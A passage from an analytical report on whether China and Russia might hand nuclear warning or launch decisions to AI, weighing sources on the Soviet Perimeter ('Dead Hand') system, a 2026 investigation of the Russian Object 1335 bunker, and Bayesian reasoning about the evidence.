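China has fewer problems than Russia with the underlying AI, and its open-weight models are good enough that Russian developers build on them. Its main technical constraint is access to advanced chips, because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. This could slow the training of large general-purpose models. But a program that sorts radar tracks needs far less computing power than a frontier chatbot, so chip shortages are a poor guide to what China can do in nuclear warning.

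The Chinese military has had more trouble putting AI to use. Xi Jinping has made what China calls "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations, a top priority, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026). *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, their paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles and statements from January 2024 to July 2025. Chinese military researchers complained of too little real data, especially from underwater sensors and air combat, and of commanders who did not understand AI well enough to use it. They also worried that an enemy might feed their systems fake signals or exploit hidden ways into the software.

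Wang and colleagues found reports of Chinese units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up battlefield decisions. They caution that journal articles may not reflect what the military does in practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering AI for uses including command, surveillance and targeting. The requests show what the military wanted to buy, which may be well beyond what its units can operate.

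The RAND paper also partly supports the idea that weakness encourages automation. The Chinese military has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, including trouble judging a situation and making decisions independently. Wang and colleagues think the military might use advanced AI to make up for these failings. They add that humanoid robots, if they worked well enough, could spare it from building a larger professional maintenance force. Both forecasts concern ordinary military work, but an organisation that doubts its officers' judgement might also want software to help them assess a nuclear warning.

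The Chinese researchers want to make up for missing data by collecting more in the field, creating synthetic data and designing programs that learn from small samples. More exercises would produce real recordings of submarines and aircraft, but China's data on a nuclear attack would have to be almost entirely synthetic.

### Which old doubts about AI still hold?

Forecasts that rely on AI being too primitive have held up poorly. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research on their own, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. By 2026, AI systems were solving open problems in mathematics. An inability to handle complex reasoning is therefore no longer a good reason to expect China or Russia to avoid nuclear AI.

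The doubts about data and testing have held up better. A computer can check every step of a proof, so mathematicians can trust a result without trusting the system that produced it. Officers have no comparable way to check a program's judgement that an attack is under way before the warheads land. A more capable model might reason better about ambiguous signals, but a government would still have little way to measure how often it would be wrong in a real nuclear crisis.

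Better technology may also increase the danger for a while. Horowitz argues that militaries are unlikely to deploy AI that is plainly poor, and that accidents become rarer once it is reliable. He thinks the risk is greatest in between, when a system is impressive enough to win support but still has serious faults. This is a reason to doubt any simple claim that technical weakness holds automation back or encourages it. An improving military could be more dangerous than a backward one, particularly if its leaders judge the technology by its successes in other fields.

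### Does battlefield AI predict nuclear practice?

Russia and China are using or seeking AI for conventional warfare, and some analysts expect it to spread to their nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. AI Frontiers, by contrast, says militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions. Both claims could be true, since a military could use AI in its nuclear command system without giving it a role in the decision to launch.

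Shared equipment is one good reason to expect some automation to spread from conventional to nuclear forces. Saalman links AI to the guidance of China's DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and to China's radars and early-warning platforms, though she notes that open sources do not always show exactly what the AI does. If the same radar serves both air defence and nuclear warning, an upgrade made for one will affect the other.

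Officers who learn to rely on software in conventional units could bring that habit to a nuclear command post. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles made the final decision to fire, but they trusted their automated radar system and shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Officers could also learn from the software's failures, as Patriot crews did when the army began training them on similar cases.

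Horowitz adds a political reason to automate, arguing that an autocrat who distrusts his soldiers may welcome robots that a few loyal people can control. He extends this argument to nuclear launch, a deduction that analysts also debate in China's case. He offers no evidence that any ruler has acted on it in his nuclear forces.

The case against expecting automation to spread from drones to nuclear command is that the two jobs are so different. A drone unit can try new software, lose a few drones and correct the fault within days. It also makes thousands of decisions, so even an unreliable program may be worth having. A nuclear command may never have to decide whether to launch, and it could not recover from a mistaken launch. Even on the battlefield, Russian doctrine treats AI as an aid and leaves decisions to commanders. AI in nuclear command is currently believed to be limited to support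 functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, as reported by The News (2026).

The use of AI in conventional forces is therefore a reasonable guide to what China and Russia may do with shared sensors and intelligence software, but a poor guide to whether they would automate a launch order. It could also raise nuclear risk without being part of a nuclear command system. CNAS treats this as a separate category of risk, in which AI-enabled conventional forces become entangled with nuclear ones. For instance, a drone network built to find conventional missile launchers might also find nuclear ones, and the country that owns the launchers could not be sure which kind the drones were looking for.

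## Which sources does each side trust, and why?

Podvig bases his account of Perimeter mainly on Soviet documents and the recollections of a few insiders. The Pentagon bases its account of China's missile silos partly on intelligence that it does not publish. Some of the disagreement about automation comes from this difference in sources, because each kind is good evidence for only some claims.

| Kind of source | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
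|---|---|---|---|
| Archives | Belyakov's 1985 memorandum | What officials proposed or complained about at the time | Covers one moment and seldom explains motives |
| Participants' testimony | Korobushin's 1992 interview | How people ran a system, and why | Faulty memory, pride or loyalty can distort it |
| Military journals and veterans' newspapers | Khalin's article on the Russian bunker | Ideas, and capabilities that the writer claims | The forces may never have used them |
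| Official statements | The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden | Declared policy | Vague wording that outsiders cannot check |
| US government reports | The Pentagon's annual report on China | Conclusions drawn from intelligence | Readers cannot see the evidence |
| Imagery and procurement records | The cable bought for the Russian bunker | What a state built or bought, and when | Rarely any sign of who gives the launch order |

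Analysts with access to secret evidence can still reach wrong conclusions. Hines and colleagues compared American Cold War assessments with what former Soviet officials said afterwards. They found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the leadership feared nuclear war. The researchers also thought interviews were in many respects better than written records, which rarely show why someone made a decision. But the officials had a motive to look peaceful in hindsight. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study for the Pentagon, was not entirely persuaded by its claims about the power of the Soviet arms industry.

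### When the witnesses disagree

Korobushin, the former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told an American interviewer in December 1992 that a machine could launch every surviving missile without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later the same interviewer spoke to Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the sensors for this automatic trigger. The head of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Party secretary for military industry, approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and nobody built the trigger. Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on Korobushin's advice.

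This may explain why Belyakov, a Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained in 1985 that automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Surikov thought the rejection came after September 1984, when Akhromeev took over the General Staff. If he was right, the arms industry and its Party supervisors wanted automatic retaliation and the generals refused it. That would support the restraint view, though the restraint would have come from the military, not the Party. But this is only Surikov's account, which the interviewer wrote up from notes.

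A third witness, Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya nevertheless report that "several" interviewees described the automatic trigger as deployed, to be activated only in a crisis. Their passage on the subject cites four people, but two of them, Danilevich and Surikov, said the opposite. The other two are Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev of the Central Committee. Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office, although the interviewers usually tried to question people alone so that colleagues would not influence one another's answers. The two men are therefore not fully independent witnesses.

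Belyakov's memorandum, Surikov and Danilevich together make a better case than Korobushin, at least for the years up to 1985. But Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, and it is hard to see why he would describe a machine he had helped to stop.

### How the Western account of Perimeter changed

Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution researcher and former American missile launch officer, made the system public in October 1993. In his New York Times article *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) said he had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and that American officials had corroborated key details.

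Blair's main example was an exercise on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair's interviews, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to the first missile. That missile took off and relayed the order to the second. Tracking data alone could not have revealed the connection between the launches. The interviews explained the connection, and the tracking data made the interviews more credible. But since people had switched the system on, the exercise was evidence only that the last steps were automatic.

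Blair wrote that once the General Staff had activated the station, "only a small team" had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that everything else was automatic. Some American intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support his report, according to a New York Times story carried by the Roanoke Times (1993). Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military who had advised the CIA, found the report "quite credible" because many of the pieces were already known. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said his instinct was that the Russians wouldn't do such a thing, but added that they had already done other things people had said they would never do.

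According to Khodorkovsky, Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. His article "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch" appeared in the New York Times a few months after Blair's.

Blair and Yarynich both describe people in the bunker, but in Blair's article they carry out a procedure, while in Yarynich's account they can decide not to launch. The two accounts therefore differ less than the popular story suggests, but the difference matters a great deal for judging whether a machine could start a nuclear war.

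David Hoffman, an American journalist, brought the corrected version to a much larger audience in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. He drew on Yarynich and on Kataev's papers. In his account, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic machine, but the leaders were reluctant to build it, and the system that entered service left the last decision to officers deep underground. The book's title may have undercut the correction, because "Dead Hand" is also the popular name for a machine that fires by itself.

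### What outlived the correction

Later coverage repeated Blair's report but left out the early doubts about it. The Independent covered the report the next day with the caveat "if one of the most respected" American experts "is to be believed", and said other specialists thought his theory unlikely but possible. *Defense*, a later article in Reason magazine, called the report the "acknowledgment" of a machine that could launch missiles automatically if an attack disabled the Russian high command.

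Part of the confusion comes from Blair. In 2006 a reader of Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, quoted a later article in which Blair wrote that the system could launch almost the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied that missiles could leave their silos without any action by their crews, but that this had little or nothing to do with a machine deciding to retaliate, and that Blair was confusing the two. The reader also quoted a Wikipedia page, which somebody edited after Podvig said it was wrong.

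The old version still appeared in other sources. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a blog post by a writer on doomsday weapons, compares the computer to a spider waiting at the centre of its web for evidence of an attack. A 2016 RAND study, hosted by Russia Matters, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without "real-time commands from national leadership". That is consistent even with Yarynich's version, because the officers in the bunker are not the national leadership, but a reader could easily conclude that nobody is involved.

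The mistake is not confined to one side of the debate. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that fully autonomous nuclear weapons are "not terribly likely", which is close to the restraint view. It then cites Perimeter as an example of a great power accepting automatic nuclear use. If Yarynich was right, this counterexample to the paper's own argument may not exist. By contrast, writers who worry that Russia might automate nuclear use correctly describe Perimeter, in a War on the Rocks article, as passing authority to a lower-level official.

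### What the footnotes contain

Podvig's 2025 paper on Soviet false alarms has 17 footnotes in its section on nuclear operations, none of which cites an American government assessment. Five cite Yarynich's 2003 book, and two cite Podvig's own interview with the former Soviet official Gennady Khromov. Nine cite Podvig's earlier work, some of which reproduces or discusses archival documents such as Belyakov's memorandum. The rest cite an official Russian history and two versions of Russia's nuclear policy.

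These are the right sources for a claim about Soviet practice, though Podvig warns that the record is "fragmentary and incomplete". They provide much less evidence about Russia today, so he infers that the basic procedures have stayed the same. Someone who thinks the war in Ukraine has changed Russian leaders' fears could accept all 17 footnotes and still reject that inference.

The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?*, a late 2025 essay by the commentator Gordon Chang, predicts automation with much more certainty. Twelve of its 22 notes cite phone calls, emails and text messages from four other commentators. These notes cover eight exchanges, some cited more than once. Chang gives no source for his claim that Russia has already put nuclear weapons under "autonomous control".

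Chang's main evidence about China is a newspaper report that Beijing rejected American proposals on AI and nuclear launch at talks in Geneva in May 2024. He infers from this that China will use AI to control launches. But a government might reject a proposal because it distrusts the country making it, and Chang doesn't mention that Xi and Biden agreed on a statement about human control six months later. He also writes that procedures required Stanislav Petrov to authorise a retaliatory launch in 1983, although Petrov's job was to report on the warning data.

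Chang's essay is opinion journalism and poorly represents the pressure view as a whole. Schwartz and Horowitz, who share some of his worry, rely on their own survey experiments.

AI Frontiers, on the restraint side, relies partly on formal sources, such as China's chairman responsibility system and the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden. These are good evidence of who is supposed to decide, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Saltini found that all five nuclear powers she studied support keeping "humans-in-the-loop", but that it is unclear how far they agree on what it means.

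The 2025 CNAS report describes its purpose as "synthesizing" existing analysis for non-specialists. The notes to its introduction cite a congressional commission, a State Department advisory board, two earlier CNAS reports and a magazine article. The report is useful for seeing how the arguments fit together, but it adds little evidence for any of them. Other writers then build on it. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, for example, links to the CNAS press release, which summarizes the report.

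### Counting one witness several times

When many publications repeat a claim, the repetition adds evidence only if they have separate sources. Suppose an analyst starts with a *prior* of 20 per cent, meaning the probability she gives a claim before seeing new evidence. She then reads a report with a *likelihood ratio* of four, meaning the report would be four times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false. This raises her estimate to 50 per cent. Two more independent reports with the same ratio would raise it to about 94 per cent, but if they only repeat the first, it should stay at 50.

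The story of Perimeter has several such repetitions. One chain runs like this:

1. Yarynich and other Soviet insiders talk to Blair.
2. Blair publishes his article in 1993.
3. Smith, who credits Blair with revealing the first details, describes the system in a book about doomsday weapons.
4. The Times Literary Supplement reviews the book.
5. A columnist at Slate reads the review, and asks whether an "antiquated automated dead-hand system" could launch missiles after an accidental or terrorist nuclear attack on Russia.

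A reader could find four publications here, all of which depend on Blair's interviews.

The same thing happened in September 2009, when KPBS (2009), an American public radio station, introduced Perimeter by citing two books released that month and an article in Wired magazine. These sources are less independent than they seem, because Yarynich is the central witness in the Wired article and was also one of Hoffman's sources. The Wired article opens with him whispering about the system in a Washington restaurant, as the excerpt in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* shows. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) called the article a "public unveiling", although Blair had publicly unveiled the system sixteen years earlier.

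Even careful authors can cite two works that may share a source. Podvig writes that a reserve command post must establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone before it can issue a launch order. He cites Yarynich's book and a 2001 book that he edited himself. The relevant chapter of the 2001 book relied mainly on Blair, who had relied on Yarynich, so both citations may lead back to Yarynich. It is impossible to say how much of this detail came from him, because Blair also interviewed many other officers.

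None of this puts Perimeter's existence in doubt. Korobushin described the command missiles to his American interviewer ten months before Blair's article appeared. There is much less testimony about how much freedom the officers in the bunker have. That question matters most for automation, and Podvig says the answer is unknown.

Academic sources can also look more independent than they are. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a doctoral thesis (Hines, 1995), compares American assessments with Soviet testimony. So does a Pentagon study that Hines led and completed the same year. Anyone who cites both for the same finding is probably relying on one body of research.

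### China has no Yarynich

Soviet insiders talked because their state had collapsed. Many of Hines's interviewees were still uncomfortable with tape recorders, and in 1989 and 1990 several were far from convinced that the Cold War was over. The Chinese Communist Party is still in power, and no Chinese officer has publicly described the launch system in as much detail, so analysts of China depend much more on published texts.

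*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects and translates many of these texts. One passage lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and supporting decisions, improving command systems, and giving missile launchers more autonomy. The passage is about the technology in general and does not mention China building any of it, but an analyst who expects automation could quote the third use as a Chinese ambition. Even a review of more than 100 Chinese studies would reveal little about what a duty officer actually does.

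The Soviet case shows how badly published texts can mislead. In the late 1970s the American historian Richard Pipes argued, largely from Soviet military writings, that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. Later interviews with Soviet officials suggested otherwise. According to Burr and Savranskaya, a 1968 Defence Ministry study had concluded that the Soviet Union could not win even if it struck first, and nobody in the leadership believed the official line that the country would survive. Western analysts could check the published texts only after Soviet officials began to talk. They cannot yet check Chinese texts this way, whether enthusiastic articles about military AI or promises to keep humans in control.

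Chinese texts can also rely on Western sources. In the collection by Su and Yuan, two Chinese military analysts draw on a 2019 article by James Johnson, a Western academic, for their remarks on AI in the nuclear field. A Western author who quoted them as evidence of Chinese thinking could be repeating Johnson's views. The collection was also one of four background papers for the study by Saltini, so a reader who cites both works on Chinese attitudes may be counting the same articles twice. The same State Department bureau funded both works and commissioned the study by McDonnell and colleagues. The shared funder is no reason to distrust the three works, which come from two institutions, but they are less independent of one another than they appear.

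When analysts of China lack texts to cite, they turn to analogy, usually with Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Chang goes straight from describing Russia's system to predicting that China will follow. This reliance on analogy makes it more harmful to repeat the old mistake that Perimeter was fully automatic. If Soviet leaders had given the final decision to a machine, there would be a precedent for a Communist Party doing so. But Yarynich said they left it to officers in a bunker. If so, the precedent is for predelegation, which China's leaders are not known to have accepted either.

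## Why did experts read the 2026 documents on a Russian command bunker in opposite ways?

In late September 2026, three news organisations published new evidence about Dead Hand, the Soviet backup system that many writers treat as a precedent. The Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had traced years of building work on a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Some specialists concluded that Russia was bringing Dead Hand back into service. Podvig replied within days that nobody had ever switched it off.

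The experts all looked at much the same purchases, but they disagreed about what the bunker had been doing before 2018 and how surprising the work was. They were also often addressing different claims.

### What Russia bought

Danwatch spent many months of 2024 copying more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military procurement. The authorities kept trying to restrict access, so the journalists used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) gives a total of around 2.5 million documents and public records, including procurement files that go back to 2011.

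From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for the site, which it calls Object 1335. The orders included at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and 170 kilometres of steel pipe, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026). The true amounts are probably larger, because Danwatch counted only what it could document with certainty. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete.

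Much of the electrical and ventilation equipment went in during a single year:

| Item | Total, 2018 to August 2024 | In 2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cable | About 600 km | 361 km |
| Ventilation units | 182 | 160 |
| Transformers | 30 | 30 |
| Lamps | 14,000 | 5,429 |

Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, so the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cannot have been the motive for starting the project, though it may have affected Russian fears afterwards. Some of the files date from as early as 2011, so the jump in 2018 is probably real and not just the start of the record. The end of the record is artificial, because Danwatch collected the files in 2024.

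Construction records show at least 24 underground chambers sharing one compressed-air system. The main entrance and the emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line, and a former soldier at the base said people could travel through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show heaps of excavated rock and what appear to be six new entrances. One procurement document describes a site with control, communications and security systems and permanent facilities for staff on combat duty.

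In 2019 the ministry also bought refrigeration equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts, enough to cool a lot of electronics running continuously. The equipment could be for a data centre, as someone looking for AI might assume, or for powerful radio transmitters, which also produce a great deal of heat. An automatic system might also need hardly any computing, if it only follows a rule that sends a launch order under fixed conditions. The cooling equipment therefore doesn't show whether a person or a machine gives the order.

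The Sunday Times says it cannot confirm exactly what some parts of the site are for, according to a summary by the Russian business news outlet BFM.ru (*The Times*, 2026). The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions.

### What the officers wrote

Cable and cement do not connect the bunker with Perimeter. For that the journalists relied on articles by Russian officers, above all Viktor Khalin, the retired major general. Khalin helped develop the Soviet system and led its modernisation from 2005 to 2010, according to Lrytas' *Rusija prikėlinėja „Negyvąją ranką* (2026), a Lithuanian report on the investigation. The Insider gives the main dates:

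- **2022:** Khalin writes that work is under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty.
- **2023:** The site goes on combat duty after years of trial operation, according to an article that a Colonel Y. Andreyev published in 2025.
- **2026:** Khalin writes that the site has the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

"Combat duty" is the Russian term for standing ready to carry out a wartime task, and "experimental combat duty" is a trial before formal acceptance. These dates don't show whether the whole bunker first became ready in 2023 or only its new equipment did. Khalin's wording suggests it was only the equipment, since he was writing about an automation system. A command post can keep working with old equipment while engineers test the replacement.

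Khalin's best-known statement is that after the upgrade the system can work "как в автоматизированном, так и в автоматическом режиме", which Podvig translates as "both in automated and in automatic mode". Soviet technical standards distinguished the two similar adjectives, using *avtomatizirovannaya* for a system of people working with machines and *avtomaticheskaya* for one that runs without people. Khalin had worked on this equipment for years and would have known the difference, so he probably meant that once someone has switched on the automatic mode, the system can send a launch order without further human action. Other writers use the terms less carefully, including Podvig, who in the same post once writes "automated mode" for the version that needs no further human input.

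The statement describes what the system can do, but leaves open whether any Russian leader has ever switched on the automatic mode, even in an exercise, and whether there is a plan to do so in a crisis. It also leaves open the conditions under which the system would fire. A system that waits for dozens of nuclear explosions and an hour of silence from Moscow is much less likely to fire by mistake than one that reacts to a single explosion and a broken link. It is unclear, too, how easily someone could stop the sequence. Soviet planners rejected one early design for Perimeter because they feared they could not stop it.

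It is not even entirely clear what Khalin was presenting as new. Khodorkovsky, who takes the statement as evidence of a change, paraphrases him as writing that Russia's leaders now have "virtually reliable technical means" for both modes. Khalin may have been announcing a new function or expressing pride that an old one finally worked properly. He published in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper where a retired general might well celebrate a project he had led, which is a reason to discount his adjectives more than his basic claim.

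The choice of newspaper is also weak evidence about intentions. Belyakov wanted Moscow to notify the adversary, and an article in a veterans' newspaper is a poor way to do that. If Russia has adopted an automatic mode, it is probably not using it as Belyakov proposed, but it could still be keeping the mode without announcing it, to guarantee retaliation.

### Revival, reinforcement or upkeep

The Sunday Times described the bunker as the revival of a Cold War programme, as InternetUA's summary of its article (2026) recounts, and quoted several specialists. Others appeared in Danwatch's report. Their main readings were these:

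| Reader | What the work is | Why Russia did it |
|---|---|---|
| The Sunday Times | A revival of Dead Hand | Putin is preparing for a Western attack |
| Jeffrey Lewis, nuclear security expert at Stanford | Probably a return to operation | Worry about growing American capabilities |
| Andy Weber, former US assistant secretary of defence | He sees no reason to doubt a reactivation | Putin's fear of decapitation |
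| Tom Røseth, Norwegian military academic | Deeper digging and stronger protection | Bunker-busting bombs and a tenser relationship with the West |
| Podvig | An upgrade of a site that was already working | The ordinary need for a command system that survives an attack |

"Reactivation" makes sense only if the site had been inactive. Danwatch writes that military analysts had for decades believed the site was dormant, but outsiders' belief is much weaker evidence than a record of a shutdown would be. Podvig's evidence that it was not dormant is a poster showing the history of military unit 20003, which runs the site. The Dossier Center found and published a photograph of the poster.

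According to the poster, Soviet engineers first proposed a command post of "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. In 1981 they drew up plans for a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces. Their measurements showed that the mountain's rock let radio signals through unusually well. Construction began in 1982 and "continues to the present day". Podvig thinks the full chronology leaves no doubt that the site has been operating for some time and that nobody ever deactivated it.

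A unit's own history might well leave out periods of neglect, and the bunker may have been in poor condition for some of the time, but that would not mean it had closed. Podvig has the better evidence on this point. He notes that the Dossier Center, which had access to the investigation's material, also avoided the word "reactivation", and he discloses that the Center's article quotes him.

Some of the disagreement is about what "Dead Hand" means. Podvig uses it for the whole Soviet approach to retaliation, in which officers can send the launch order after the leadership is gone. Perimeter is one of the communication systems that can carry this order, and Object 1335 is one of several reserve posts that can send it. Under his definition, there was nothing to bring back, but an analyst who uses "Dead Hand" to mean the equipment in this bunker can reasonably say it returned to operation when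 the bunker went on combat duty in 2023.

Lewis may be closer to Podvig than the headlines suggest. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, he told Danwatch that "the simplest explanation" was that Russia was probably putting Dead Hand back into operation. But in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's report on the upgrade (2026), he says that Dead Hand is apparently undergoing a large-scale modernisation. Podvig would dispute the claim that Russia is putting the system back into operation much more than the claim that it is modernising it.

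### Fear or routine?

Røseth's reading fits the purchases best. The ministry bought rock-drilling parts and blast-resistant equipment, and more entrances would make it harder to trap the staff by collapsing a tunnel. He also mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those strikes cannot have prompted the work, because the United States first dropped its largest such bombs there in June 2025, ten months after the last purchases the investigators counted. But Russian planners had known about the bombs for years and could have started digging because of them.

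Lewis similarly said he was not surprised that states are putting more underground as conventional weapons become more accurate, according to InternetUA. This is consistent with the fear of conventional strikes that CNA found in Russian military writing.

Weber puts more weight on Putin's personality. In *Afsløring af dommedagsplan*, a report for the Danish newspaper B.T. by Christensen (2026), he called Putin "very paranoid" about decapitation strikes and said Putin always had been. If that is true, it helps explain why Putin would pay for such a bunker. But a long-standing fear doesn't explain why the large orders began in 2018. Weber also said the expansion was consistent with a decade of growing investment in missiles, warheads and command systems, which better explains the timing.

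Podvig rejects the talk of paranoia, arguing that any nuclear-armed state needs a command system that can survive an attack. This is a fair objection to treating the bunker's reinforcement as a sign of paranoia, but a sensible precaution can still be motivated by fear. Analysts who think Russia's fear is excessive and those who think it is ordinary prudence would both expect Russia to reinforce this bunker.

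None of these motives requires an automatic launch mode. Better protection for the officers inside could substitute for one, since a machine adds little while officers are alive and willing to send the order.

Some of the coverage went well beyond the evidence. An article in Rossiyskaya Gazeta summarises Danwatch's findings and then adds, without giving a source, that an autonomous system "based on artificial intelligence" decides when to launch the command missiles. It also describes, as an existing option, a timer that triggers the system unless someone stops it, much like the design that Soviet planners are thought to have rejected. It quotes a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently a garbled reference to Valery Yarynich, who said that officers made the final decision. Analysts might still treat the article as an official admission because the Russian government owns the newspaper.

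The Russian academician Arbatov, by contrast, told BFM.ru that foreign press reports about the secret system were mostly conjecture. His warning is reasonable for claims about how the system works, but it does not apply to the thousands of orders for building materials.

### Did Podvig change his mind?

The Insider quotes Podvig's 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'" to show that he described the system the same way long before the investigation. But the statement seems at first to contradict his reply to Khalin that the automatic capability had existed in the 1980s.

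The two statements may be about different equipment. In 2006 Podvig was describing Perimeter's rockets, which take off only when a command post sends the order. In 2026 he was describing the command post, where the signal that turns on a red light could also go straight to the launch circuit. On this reading, the automatic response could have been in the command post that controls Perimeter, though never in Perimeter itself.

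That resolves only part of the contradiction. In 2006 Podvig also wrote that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic "doomsday machine", and a command post that could retaliate without its officers would come close to being one.

He may also have used "existed" loosely. Podvig writes that the Soviet procedure made it possible "in principle" to go from the preliminary command to the launch order without human involvement. Engineers who already had the sensors and the launch circuit could presumably have connected them. But the document he cites, Belyakov's complaint about a neglected proposal, is not evidence that anyone did. Surikov said that he had helped design an automatic trigger but that nobody had built it.

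If Surikov was right, Khalin's team may have turned an old idea into working equipment for the first time. Podvig would then be right that the idea was old but wrong to suggest that the upgrade added little. The dates are consistent with this. Podvig published his denial in April 2006, when Khalin's modernisation had only recently begun, so "does not have" could have been true then but no longer true by 2010.

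The main witness on the other side is Korobushin, who said in 1992 that the trigger already existed. The evidence that the option is old is therefore mostly one disputed interview and an inference about what Soviet engineers could have done. Podvig's claim that the site was never deactivated has firmer support.

### How the same evidence can widen a disagreement

A simple piece of probability theory helps to separate these disputes. Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. In its most convenient form it uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

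**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are simply the analyst's prior written as odds, and the posterior odds are the odds after she has seen the evidence.

News coverage encouraged loose claims, such as the claim that Russia is handing its launch order to a machine. To use invented numbers, suppose one analyst gives this claim a prior probability of 10 per cent and another gives it 50 per cent. Both think the investigation's findings are twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.

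The first analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2 gives 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The second analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

The two analysts have read the same documents and agree about how strong the evidence is, and neither has made a mistake. Even so, the first can still say that the claim is probably false and the second that it is probably true. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 40 percentage points to about 48, although the second analyst's odds are nine times the first's both before and after. People usually argue in percentages, so each side could think that the other had ignored the evidence.

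Analysts whose initial estimates differ widely have often studied different cases. Someone who has spent years on Soviet archives, which describe rejected automatic triggers and officers in bunkers, might start near 10 per cent, while someone who has mainly studied Russian fears of decapitation might start much higher.

### What does a new bunker count for?

The analysts also disagree about the likelihood ratio, which depends partly on how likely Russia would have been to rebuild the bunker if it had no interest in a machine that gives the launch order.

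One analyst might think Russia was very likely to upgrade the bunker even if it did not want an automatic mode, because the site dates from the 1980s, American weapons have become more accurate, and Russia was modernising its nuclear forces anyway. She might put the chance of an upgrade at 90 per cent if Russia wanted an automatic mode and 80 per cent if it did not. The ratio is 90 divided by 80, or about 1.1, so for her the steel and cable are very weak evidence that Russia wanted an automatic mode.

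An analyst who thinks the site was dormant would find the work more surprising. He might believe that Russia would have spent so much on it only because of a major change of plan, and put the chances at 90 and 30 per cent, a ratio of 3. The argument over "reactivation" therefore affects the argument over automation, although they are about different things. One step in his reasoning is weak, because even a major change of plan might only have been a decision to keep more officers alive underground.

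A third analyst might see a strong bunker as an alternative to an automatic system. If she thought Russia was 60 per cent likely to upgrade the bunker if it wanted an automatic mode and 75 per cent likely if it did not, the ratio of the two would be 0.8, and the purchases would make her less worried.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (the bunker replaces a machine) | 8% | 44% |
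| About 1.1 (an upgrade was due anyway) | 11% | 53% |
| 2 (the first example) | 18% | 67% |
| 3 (the work needs a special explanation) | 25% | 75% |

A ratio close to 1 is the most defensible for the building work alone, because most of what the ministry bought would be useful in any deep command post, whether a person or an automatic system gives the order. Twice as much cement would be better evidence that the bunker is large, but it would hardly strengthen the case that it is automatic.

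Unlike the purchases, Khalin's statement is about automation, and he would have been less likely to make it if the automatic mode did not exist. An analyst should therefore consider it separately, but must first decide which claim it supports.

### "Has the option" and "runs it that way"

The loose claim that Russia is handing its launch order to a machine combines two narrower ones. One is that the system has an automatic mode, and the other is that Russia's leaders plan to switch that mode on in a crisis. The system could easily have the mode without leaders planning to use it.

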